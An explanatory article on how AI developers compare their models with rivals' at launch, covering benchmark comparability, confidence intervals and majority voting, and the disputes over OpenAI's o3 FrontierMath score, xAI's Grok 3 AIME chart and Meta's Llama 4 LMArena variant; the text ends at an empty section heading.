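# How AI developers compare new models with their rivals' at launch, and what the comparisons are worth as safety claims

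## What a comparison between AI models claims

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, release new versions every few months and publish a comparison with competitors' models alongside most releases. The comparison may be a table of test scores, a chart, or a phrase such as "the world's most aligned model". A comparative claim is a developer's statement that its model is better, safer or no more dangerous than rivals' models, whether or not it names those models.

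The evidence usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 scientific and engineering tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Anyone with access to a model can run such a test, and whether two scores can be compared depends on how each tester set it up.

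### The parts of a launch comparison

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed the usual format. At the top of the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend, even when it could gain by doing otherwise.

The table further down, which OpenAI changed after publication, has forty rows of benchmark results and six columns for Astra, OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many cells contain only a dash, and the Google model has scores in only eight rows. A dash may mean that nobody ran the test or that the rival's model refused to answer the questions. It does not mean that the model scored badly.

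Seventeen footnotes follow the table, and some change how its figures should be interpreted. On a benchmark of recent software vulnerabilities, the table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% and Astra at 39.0%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a cap on the number of steps lowered the older model's score, and that it reached 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. Compared with that result, Astra's score is three to four times as high, rather than seven.

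The last part is the system card, the technical and safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) and deception of users. It also includes alignment tests by outside groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

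Most people see a much shorter version of the comparison. When OpenAI launched an earlier model, GPT-5.5, Mint reduced the company's table to a tally of first places, with fifteen for GPT-5.5, seven for Claude Opus 4.7 and two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a tally gives a lead of 78.7% to 78.0% on a computer-use test the same weight as a lead of 13 points.

### What must match for two scores to be comparable

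Two scores are comparable if the testers used the same model version, effort setting, number of attempts, harness, prompt, tasks, grader and safeguard settings, and ran the tests around the same date. Published comparisons rarely meet all these conditions, and some conditions matter far more than others.

A model's version and its safeguards need to be considered together, because one name can cover several systems. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with strict filters, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser filters for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. Filters can affect a score much more when they cover the subject of the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company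 Vals AI scored the earlier Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. When a weaker Claude model answered the questions that the filters blocked, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When every refusal counted as an error, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Both scores are correct, the first for a user who gets the substitute model's answers and the second for a user who doesn't.

The effort setting limits how much computation a model can use for reasoning before it answers, and this setting alone can determine a ranking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that on one independent index Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting and ties with its competitors one step lower. More effort does not always help. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, because at higher settings it made small, unrequested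 changes that the grader penalised. OpenAI's table for Astra gives the best score achieved at any effort setting, whereas Anthropic's standard configuration is maximum effort.

Measures that treat repeated attempts differently can look alike on a chart. Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single attempt. Testers often repeat the whole benchmark and average the results, as Anthropic did with 16 attempts per problem on a physics test. Averaging makes the score less variable without raising it. Under cons@64 (for "consensus"), the model answers each question 64 times, and only its most common answer counts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts and spreads its errors over many wrong answers. Its expected score on that question is 0.4 under pass@1 and close to 1 under cons@64. If most of its attempts give the same wrong answer, cons@64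 lowers its expected score instead. A chart that shows cons@64 for one company's model and only pass@1 for another's compares two different quantities, which was the complaint about xAI's chart for Grok 3 in 2025. Another measure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering benchmark on the first try and 99.2% within four.

The harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. For agents, it matters more than almost anything else in the set-up. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding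 evals* describes a test of one Claude model on an older version of Terminal-Bench, in which engineers changed only the memory and processing power available. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous set-up than with the strictest. The wording of the prompt matters less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied prompts and sampling settings for an OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

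Readers can miss that one system in a comparison had access to tools and another did not. Business Standard printed a table in which Claude Mythos scored 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI scored 50.0%. The newspaper noted beneath the table that Anthropic's figure came from a run with tools and Sakana's from a text-only run. Sakana's system also combined several models, using software to assign work to them.

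Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the much stronger Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Testers also drop or repair tasks. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble, and Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 of 71 problems in a physics benchmark before using them. The grader may be a set of automatic checks or another language model, and Epoch AI found that the choice of grading model can have a sizeable effect. Results also depend on when the test is run, because outside services often run a new model badly in its first weeks, developers can adjust their filters at any time, and questions that were new one month may be in the training data of a model released the next.

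### Where a rival's score comes from

A company that launches a model has three ways to get a competitor's scores for its comparison table. It can copy them from the competitor's report, copy them from a public leaderboard, or test the competitor's model itself. Anthropic uses all three, as it states in its system card.

The rival's own report tends to favor the rival's model, because the rival had every reason to look for settings that suited it. The report also omits any results the rival chose not to publish. The bias seems small on simple tests. Epoch AI compared leading developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found no significant differences, although it noted that a developer could inflate such a score by voting over many samples. That finding does not apply to tests of agents, where a developer has many more settings to choose from.

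A public leaderboard applies one set of rules and belongs to neither competitor. Bias comes in when a company compares a rival's leaderboard score with an in-house score for its own model. Anthropic did this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, comparing its own run of Fable 5.1 (55.8%) with a leaderboard score for GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%). It also let readers check how much the two kinds of score differ. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the leaderboard and 52.3% in Anthropic's own run, while Fable 5 scored 44.5% and 42.0%. The larger difference, 2.5 points, cannot account for the gap of more than 18 points between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) points out a different weakness in leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, which is that people vote for answers they like, and these are not always correct.

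A company can match the test conditions most closely by running the rival's model itself. But its engineers know their own system far better, and they may unintentionally get worse results from the competitor's. The way they access the model can alone lower its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own programming interface and a generic one.

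The size of a model's lead can depend on which developer's figures are used. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI reports 63.4% for Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, a lead of 2.5 points. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, used its own GPT-5.4 as grader and adjusted the scores for length, which it describes as the intended procedure. Anthropic reports 63.3% for Fable 5, which would reduce Astra's lead to 0.1 points.

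### How much a score varies by chance

Even with perfectly matched conditions a score is an estimate, because another set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard treatment. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

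and the range of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the usual 95% confidence interval. Take a mathematics exam with 30 questions and a model that scores 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), about 7.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%.

If a competitor scores 85%, the 5-point lead amounts to one and a half questions. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 9.8 points. The lead is only half a standard error, so it means very little. The exam would need around 440 questions for a lead of that size to pass the usual test of significance.

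The comparison becomes sharper when both models answer the same questions and the analyst works with the difference on each one. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the luck of the draw affects both and cancels out:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the exam example falls from 9.8 points to 6.9. That is a real gain, though still not enough to rescue a 5-point lead. If testers also average over repeated answers the gain is larger, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that controlled experiments of this kind can detect differences several times smaller. The catch is that the method needs results for every question. A launch table prints totals, so an outside reader usually has to fall back on the wider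 margin.

In practice the margins are often even wider. The simple formula assumes that questions are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for such tests, when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. These figures don't include the effects of differences in harness or hardware, which add further uncertainty. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about any leaderboard gap below 3 points on agent benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

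### Three comparisons that bear on safety

When a developer says its model is safer than a rival's, the claim is mainly for customers. A business that lets an agent read its email or change its files wants to know which model is least likely to exceed its instructions or obey a stranger's. In the Astra post, OpenAI wrote "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" at the top and "our most aligned model" further down. The first phrase compares Astra with every competitor's model, and to support it OpenAI would need access to all of them and a common test that measures alignment well. The second compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, which OpenAI can test in-house under identical conditions. News reports repeated one claim or the other. Engadget's headline was *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model' in the world*, while RTTNews' *OpenAI Introduces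 GPT-6 Astra With Major Advances In AI And Coding* (2026) used "its most intelligent and aligned model to date". A customer can't learn from either phrase whether the model is safe enough for the job, since the best model in a group can still be poor.

A developer that says its model is more capable at something dangerous is both advertising the model and warning about it. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", and at first gave it only to a small group of defenders, in collaboration with the US government. Officials and regulators rely on this kind of information. Anthropic has a compliance framework for assessing severe risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A buyer needs the model's score with safeguards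 on, as the product will run, but a regulator also needs the score with safeguards off and at full effort, because that is what an attacker who got past the filters would have.

"Our model adds no risk beyond theirs" is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. This claim matters most when the developer is deciding whether to release the model. The idea is common in the field. Anthropic, for example, describes dangerous "uplift" as help that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. A developer making a marginal-risk claim counts competitors' models among those sources, as OpenAI did for its downloadable gpt-oss models in 2025.

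This reverses the usual incentives. A company that wants to look better than a rival benefits when the rival's model scores low, but a company that wants to show it adds no risk benefits when the rival's model scores high and its own scores low on the dangerous task. A half-hearted test will readily produce that low score. Small benchmarks also help a company show it adds no risk. On a 30-question test like the one above, the margin of error on the difference between two separate scores is about 19 points either way, so a new model could be considerably more dangerous than its rivals and the result would still be "no significant difference".

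## OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3: scores that depended on computing effort

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. A tester can raise such a model's score by choosing a higher effort setting or by taking a vote over many answers. Both use more computation when the model is run, which researchers call test-time compute. This can make an answer hundreds of times more expensive, and launch charts often leave it out. Two public disputes that winter concerned test-time compute, one over OpenAI's o3 and the other over xAI's Grok 3.

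### A score of 25% against 2%

OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream on December 20, 2024, almost four months before releasing it. One of the main results was its score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had introduced that November. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and one problem can take a specialist hours or days. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's prediction that AI would be unable to solve the hardest ones for at least several years. According to a transcript on Coconote, the presenters said that every model then available scored below 2%, and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figure as 25.2%.

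The two numbers came from different testers. Epoch AI had tested the older models and says it gave them ample thinking time and a Python environment for trying out code. OpenAI tested o3 in-house. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch's page on its methods, confirms that Epoch had no part in that test.

The bar for o3 on OpenAI's slide had two shades. The lower part ended at 10% or below, and only the full bar passed 25%. The presenters did not explain what the two shades meant. In its charts for o1, OpenAI had used solid bars for accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) and shading for a majority vote over 64 answers, but it did not say whether the o3 slide followed the same convention.

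Another result from the same livestream indicates how much computation OpenAI was willing to use. ARC-AGI-1, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes testing o3, at OpenAI's direction, with 6 attempts per puzzle and then with 1,024. The second run used about 172 times the computation and raised the score from 76% to 88%. The first run cost $2,680 for 100 puzzles, or about $27 each. Interconnects estimated that the second cost roughly $5,000 per puzzle. It used 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the same 100 puzzles, or 57 million per puzzle.

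### OpenAI's ownership of the problems

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch withholds. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as the sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

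Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized after an Epoch contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

People wondered whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against this, and OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development. No evidence has come out that they did. But a verbal agreement is weaker protection than a set of withheld problems. Besiroglu wrote that such a set let Epoch verify results independently, but Epoch AI wrote in its clarification that it was still finalising the set. When OpenAI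 announced the 25% score, outsiders could not yet check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

Apart from any question of training, OpenAI's access also made the comparison uneven. OpenAI could run the benchmark in-house with any settings it liked. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. Google and Anthropic therefore could not run their own "aggressive" tests without OpenAI's consent.

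### Epoch AI's result of 10%

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own FrontierMath results (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The released model scored about 10%. OpenAI explained the score by saying it had tuned this version for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

Chance can't account for the 15-point gap. If OpenAI used the 180-problem version of the benchmark that existed in late 2024, its score has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Epoch's score, on 290 problems, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap is then about four times its own standard error.

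Four other explanations have been offered, and two are well documented. One is that OpenAI released a different model from the one it had previewed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this, and The Decoder adds that the released model is smaller. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, against 76% and 88% for the preview. At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. The drop on the puzzles can't be applied directly to mathematics, because OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview, but not the released model, on most of the ARC-AGI-1 data.

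The other documented explanation is the amount of computation used. OpenAI's presenters attributed the 25% to aggressive settings, and the company later told ARC Prize that the released product does not offer the level of computation used for the preview. Epoch limits how much a model can write to a million tokens per problem, up from 100,000 until November 2025. The preview's larger run on the ARC puzzles used several hundred times the old limit on each puzzle, although that was a different benchmark and OpenAI has not said how much it used on FrontierMath.

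A better harness may also have helped. Epoch AI states that OpenAI did not use Epoch's method and suggests that OpenAI's internal harness may have been more powerful. This is a guess about the FrontierMath run, but OpenAI's results on another test make it plausible. OpenAI (2025) reported in January that the smaller model o3-mini solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a public harness and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools.

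The remaining explanation is the choice of problems. Epoch notes that OpenAI may have used the older set of 180, while its own test used 290. The difference could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set includes the smaller, a model that solved those 45 and failed all 110 added problems would still have scored 15.5%.

The case of o3-mini helps to separate the causes, because OpenAI released that model on the day it published the score. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort, with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch measured 11%. Voting can't explain the gap, since OpenAI counted first attempts, and neither can Python, since Epoch's harness also lets models run it. So unless OpenAI tested a different version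 from the one it released, the set-up alone produced a threefold gap. The post also points out a discrepancy that nobody has explained. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini did nearly as well on the hardest tier (28%) as on the whole set, whereas Epoch found that the model, at medium effort, did much better on the easiest tier than on the others.

Differences in set-up therefore probably explain a good part of o3's gap too, and the change of model probably explains some of the rest, though how much is unknown.

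Some of OpenAI's December claim held up. On Epoch's own tests, the released o3 scored about 10%, while the models available in December had scored below 2%, so its lead was still very large. But customers could not get the 25% score. The 10% was also close to the score shown by the lower part of the bar on OpenAI's slide, so a caption explaining the bar's two shades might have prevented most of the dispute.

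Neither score is a precise measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's early checks suggested that about one problem in 20 contained an error. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### The missing bar in xAI's chart

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025, a week after OpenAI had rejected Musk's bid of $97.4 billion for its nonprofit arm. Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals* noted that nobody had independently verified the performance claims.

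The most disputed of them concerned AIME 2025, the two papers of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 15 questions each. The exam was a sensible choice in one respect, because it had come out a week earlier and its questions were unlikely to be in any model's training data. *MathArena* (2025) describes a public benchmark that tests models on new competitions for the same reason, with four attempts at each problem.

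In its launch post, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company reported 93.3% for Grok 3 with its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The accompanying chart placed both Grok models above o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini at its high effort setting and was OpenAI's best available model on this kind of test. For the Grok models the chart included the result of a vote over 64 answers. For o3-mini-high it had only the single-attempt score, which came from MathArena. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

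| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not given |

o3-mini-high scores highest on single attempts, the only measure available for all three models, and Grok 3 scores lowest. The two Grok models beat o3-mini-high only when their cons@64 scores, which use the most common answer from 64 attempts, are compared with its single-attempt score. Tech Edition reports that OpenAI employees objected on X that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score.

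Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "completely wrong" and said xAI had used OpenAI's own method, according to LatestLY. He had a point about the format, since OpenAI's chart of AIME 2024 results, published less than three weeks earlier, also added shaded regions for a vote over 64 answers.

OpenAI's defenders answered that its charts compared only its own models. Data Phoenix adds that the voting scores in those charts were there to show that o3-mini-high's single-attempt score beat even the older o1's voting score. The extra computation therefore favored the older model in OpenAI's charts, whereas in xAI's chart it favored the new model that xAI was promoting.

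This is a fair answer to the example Babuschkin chose, but OpenAI's FrontierMath slide from two months earlier would have been a better example. The slide compared o3 with every model on the market, used a two-shaded bar only for o3, and did not explain the shading.

The single-attempt ranking that OpenAI's staff preferred isn't very reliable either. The score for o3-mini-high looks sound, since Vals AI got 86.5% for o3-mini by averaging eight runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams. But the test has only 30 questions, so the model's 9.3-point lead over Grok 3 is fewer than three questions, and its lead over Grok 3 mini is about one and a half. By the formula for separate scores, the standard error of the difference between o3-mini-high and Grok 3 is almost 10 points, so chance could easily explain that lead.

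xAI published few other results that might have settled the matter. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* counted four language-model evaluations in the launch presentation, when competitors were publishing ten to twenty, and pointed out that nobody could tell what each model's answers had cost to produce. The article still judged Grok 3 one of the best models available. The evidence supports that much, but the AIME chart did not establish that Grok 3 was better than o3-mini-high.

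### Why voting changes a score

In a vote over *N* attempts at a question, let *p* be the probability that a single attempt gives the right answer, and *q* the probability that it gives the most popular wrong one. The right answer's expected lead in the vote, and the standard deviation of that lead, are

$$\text{lead} = N(p-q), \qquad SD = \sqrt{N\left[p+q-(p-q)^2\right]}$$

If the model in the earlier example, which is right 40% of the time, spreads its errors evenly over twelve wrong answers, each of them comes up 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about 3. The right answer's expected lead over any one wrong answer is 22.4 votes, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so it loses the overall vote in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 64 attempts.

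Voting lowers the expected score when a model favors one wrong answer over the right one, perhaps because the question contains a trap. If the model is right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, then in 64 attempts the right answer gets about 19 votes and the wrong one about 29. The right answer wins the vote only about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. With the 1,024 attempts that ARC Prize used, it would almost never win.

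On AIME 2025, voting raised Grok 3 from an average of about 23 correct answers to 28, a gain of 16 percentage points, while Grok 3 mini gained less than 9. The gain differs so much between two models from the same company that nobody can work out o3-mini-high's missing score with voting from its 86.6%, and someone would have to run the test to find it.

Voting is a legitimate way to use a model. A customer willing to pay for 64 answers can do the same, and Interconnects cites a report that OpenAI's most expensive subscription at the time used a version of it. But voting works only for questions with short answers that software can match and count, such as AIME questions, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. It doesn't work for essays or large programs, because no two answers will be the same.

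Majority voting would be the wrong measure for safety tests, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model does something forbidden in 10% of its attempts, a majority vote over 64 attempts would almost never reveal it, but someone who made 64 attempts would have a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How launches report computation in 2026

Developers have become more open about effort since these disputes. OpenAI (2025) said in its April release post for o3 and o4-mini that it had run the models at high effort in its tests of tool use. It reported o4-mini's AIME 2025 score with a Python tool both as pass@1 (99.5%) and as a vote over eight answers (100%), and warned readers not to compare these with scores from models without tools. Epoch AI now lists each effort setting separately, so GPT-5.2 appears at medium, high and "xhigh".

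A label such as "high" names a setting but doesn't specify how much computation it uses. One company's "high" may use several times as much as another's, and a company can change what the word means from one model to the next. Outside testers' token limits also affect scores. Epoch raised its limit tenfold in November 2025 because newer models kept reaching it, then reran only some recent, high-performing models.

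Listing a model's best score at any effort setting, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, is a reasonable way to show what the model can do at its best, but it biases the result slightly upward. Suppose a model's true score is the same at all five of its effort settings, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five will on average be about 2.3 points above the true score. If a rival's model with the same true score gets only one run, the first model will on average appear to lead by that amount.

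ARC Prize prints the cost next to the score, which is more informative because scores alone can hide differences in cost. In its April 2025 results, o3 at low effort and o4-mini at medium effort solved about the same share of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, both scored about 2%, but o3 cost $1.22 a puzzle and o4-mini cost $0.23.

The amount of computation also matters for findings about danger. In the same release post, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini were below its "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also reported that o3's performance kept improving when it was allowed to think for longer. A finding that a model is below a threshold applies to the amount of computation the testers used, and an attacker may be willing to pay for more.

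## Meta's Llama 4: the tested model was not the released model

A score applies only to the version of the model that was tested and the amount of computation used in the test. The o3 that OpenAI released differed from the one it had previewed four months earlier. In April 2025 Meta went further by launching Llama 4 with a score from a version it did not release.

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta said in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. It also cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the rating put Maverick in second place, above GPT-4o and just below Gemini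 2.5 Pro.

### How votes become a rating

LMArena started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site has no answer key, so the votes measure which answers people like.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents. LMArena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports rankings, which gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*), and the software picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the same probability is

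$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where *R* is a model's rating. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

A rating becomes more precise with more votes. In a close match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, and the standard error of a win rate over *n* votes is 50/√*n* percentage points. The standard error of a rating is therefore roughly 347/√*n* points, or 10 points after 1,200 votes. LMArena's policy is to list a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. Arena now also shows a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the ratings.

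The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common and the test conditions stay the same, but conditions on the site do change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. It also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Such a model's rating reflects the questions people asked when it was still in use.

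### The experimental version

Meta partly disclosed what it had done. Its launch post attributed the 1417 rating to "an experimental chat version", in a sentence about Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio". Customers who got Maverick at the advertised cost did not get the version that had received the rating. The Verge reported that Meta described that version elsewhere in its materials as "optimized for conversationality".

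LMArena responded within days, saying that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized to suit human preferences. It also promised to update its policies and released more than 2,000 votes with the answers people had voted on, according to the full statement reproduced on the blog of independent AI researcher Simon Willison. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth.

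LMArena then tested the version that people could download, which received a rating of about 1273 and ranked 32nd by April 12. The 144-point gap implies that the experimental version would win about 70% of the votes in a direct comparison between the two. Chance can't explain the gap, because even if each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the standard error of the difference would be only about 14.

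A rank of 32nd makes the released Maverick look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many ratings lay close together and that some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 on its index of seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. Maverick's score rose to 50, and Scout's from 36 to 43, after the company began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

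These results support the claim that Maverick was roughly level with GPT-4o at a much lower price, but not Meta's broader claim that it was better. Maverick did badly on very long texts. In a Fiction.live reading test with about 120,000 tokens of text, it scored 28.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

### What Meta's staff said

A more serious rumor was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because outside services had not yet set the models up properly. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge, in a comment about the leaderboard, that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

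Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models on different tests to raise its scores. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization.

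LeCun's account is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can pick the most suitable version for each test without training any of them on the test questions. But his account suggests that Meta also picked versions this way for benchmarks other than LMArena, where it had at least mentioned doing so. LeCun was leaving after a dispute over the company's direction, and had said he'd had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama. The published reports of the interview don't identify the other benchmarks, so it is unclear which of Meta's launch figures came from the released models.

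### Twenty-seven private variants

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published their study of the leaderboard, which combined several sources covering about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they said they started the study because they were frustrated by how rarely one of those models appeared.

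Their best-known finding concerns LMArena's practice of letting developers enter unreleased models under code names, see their ratings in private, and withdraw the models. To identify the developers, the researchers collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

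Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are approximate because models do not always identify their makers correctly. They also note that Meta was about to launch Llama 4 during those months, and that other developers may test just as many variants before launches. LMArena's published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did not dispute the count of 27 but rejected the charge of favoritism. It said that LMArena had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena's system could handle. It also said that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

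A developer with more private entries also gets more data, because LMArena shares the conversations with the companies whose models took part. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The researchers tested how useful such data might be by training a small model on three mixtures. With no LMArena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from the site. When 70% of the training data came from LMArena, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

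LMArena objected that another language model had judged these comparisons, and that the result is not evidence of how people would vote. The gain may well be larger or smaller with human voters. Still, the experiment shows a plausible way for a developer to raise its rating without making its model more knowledgeable, and the experimental version of Maverick did far better with voters than the released version.

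### How much the best of many variants gains by luck

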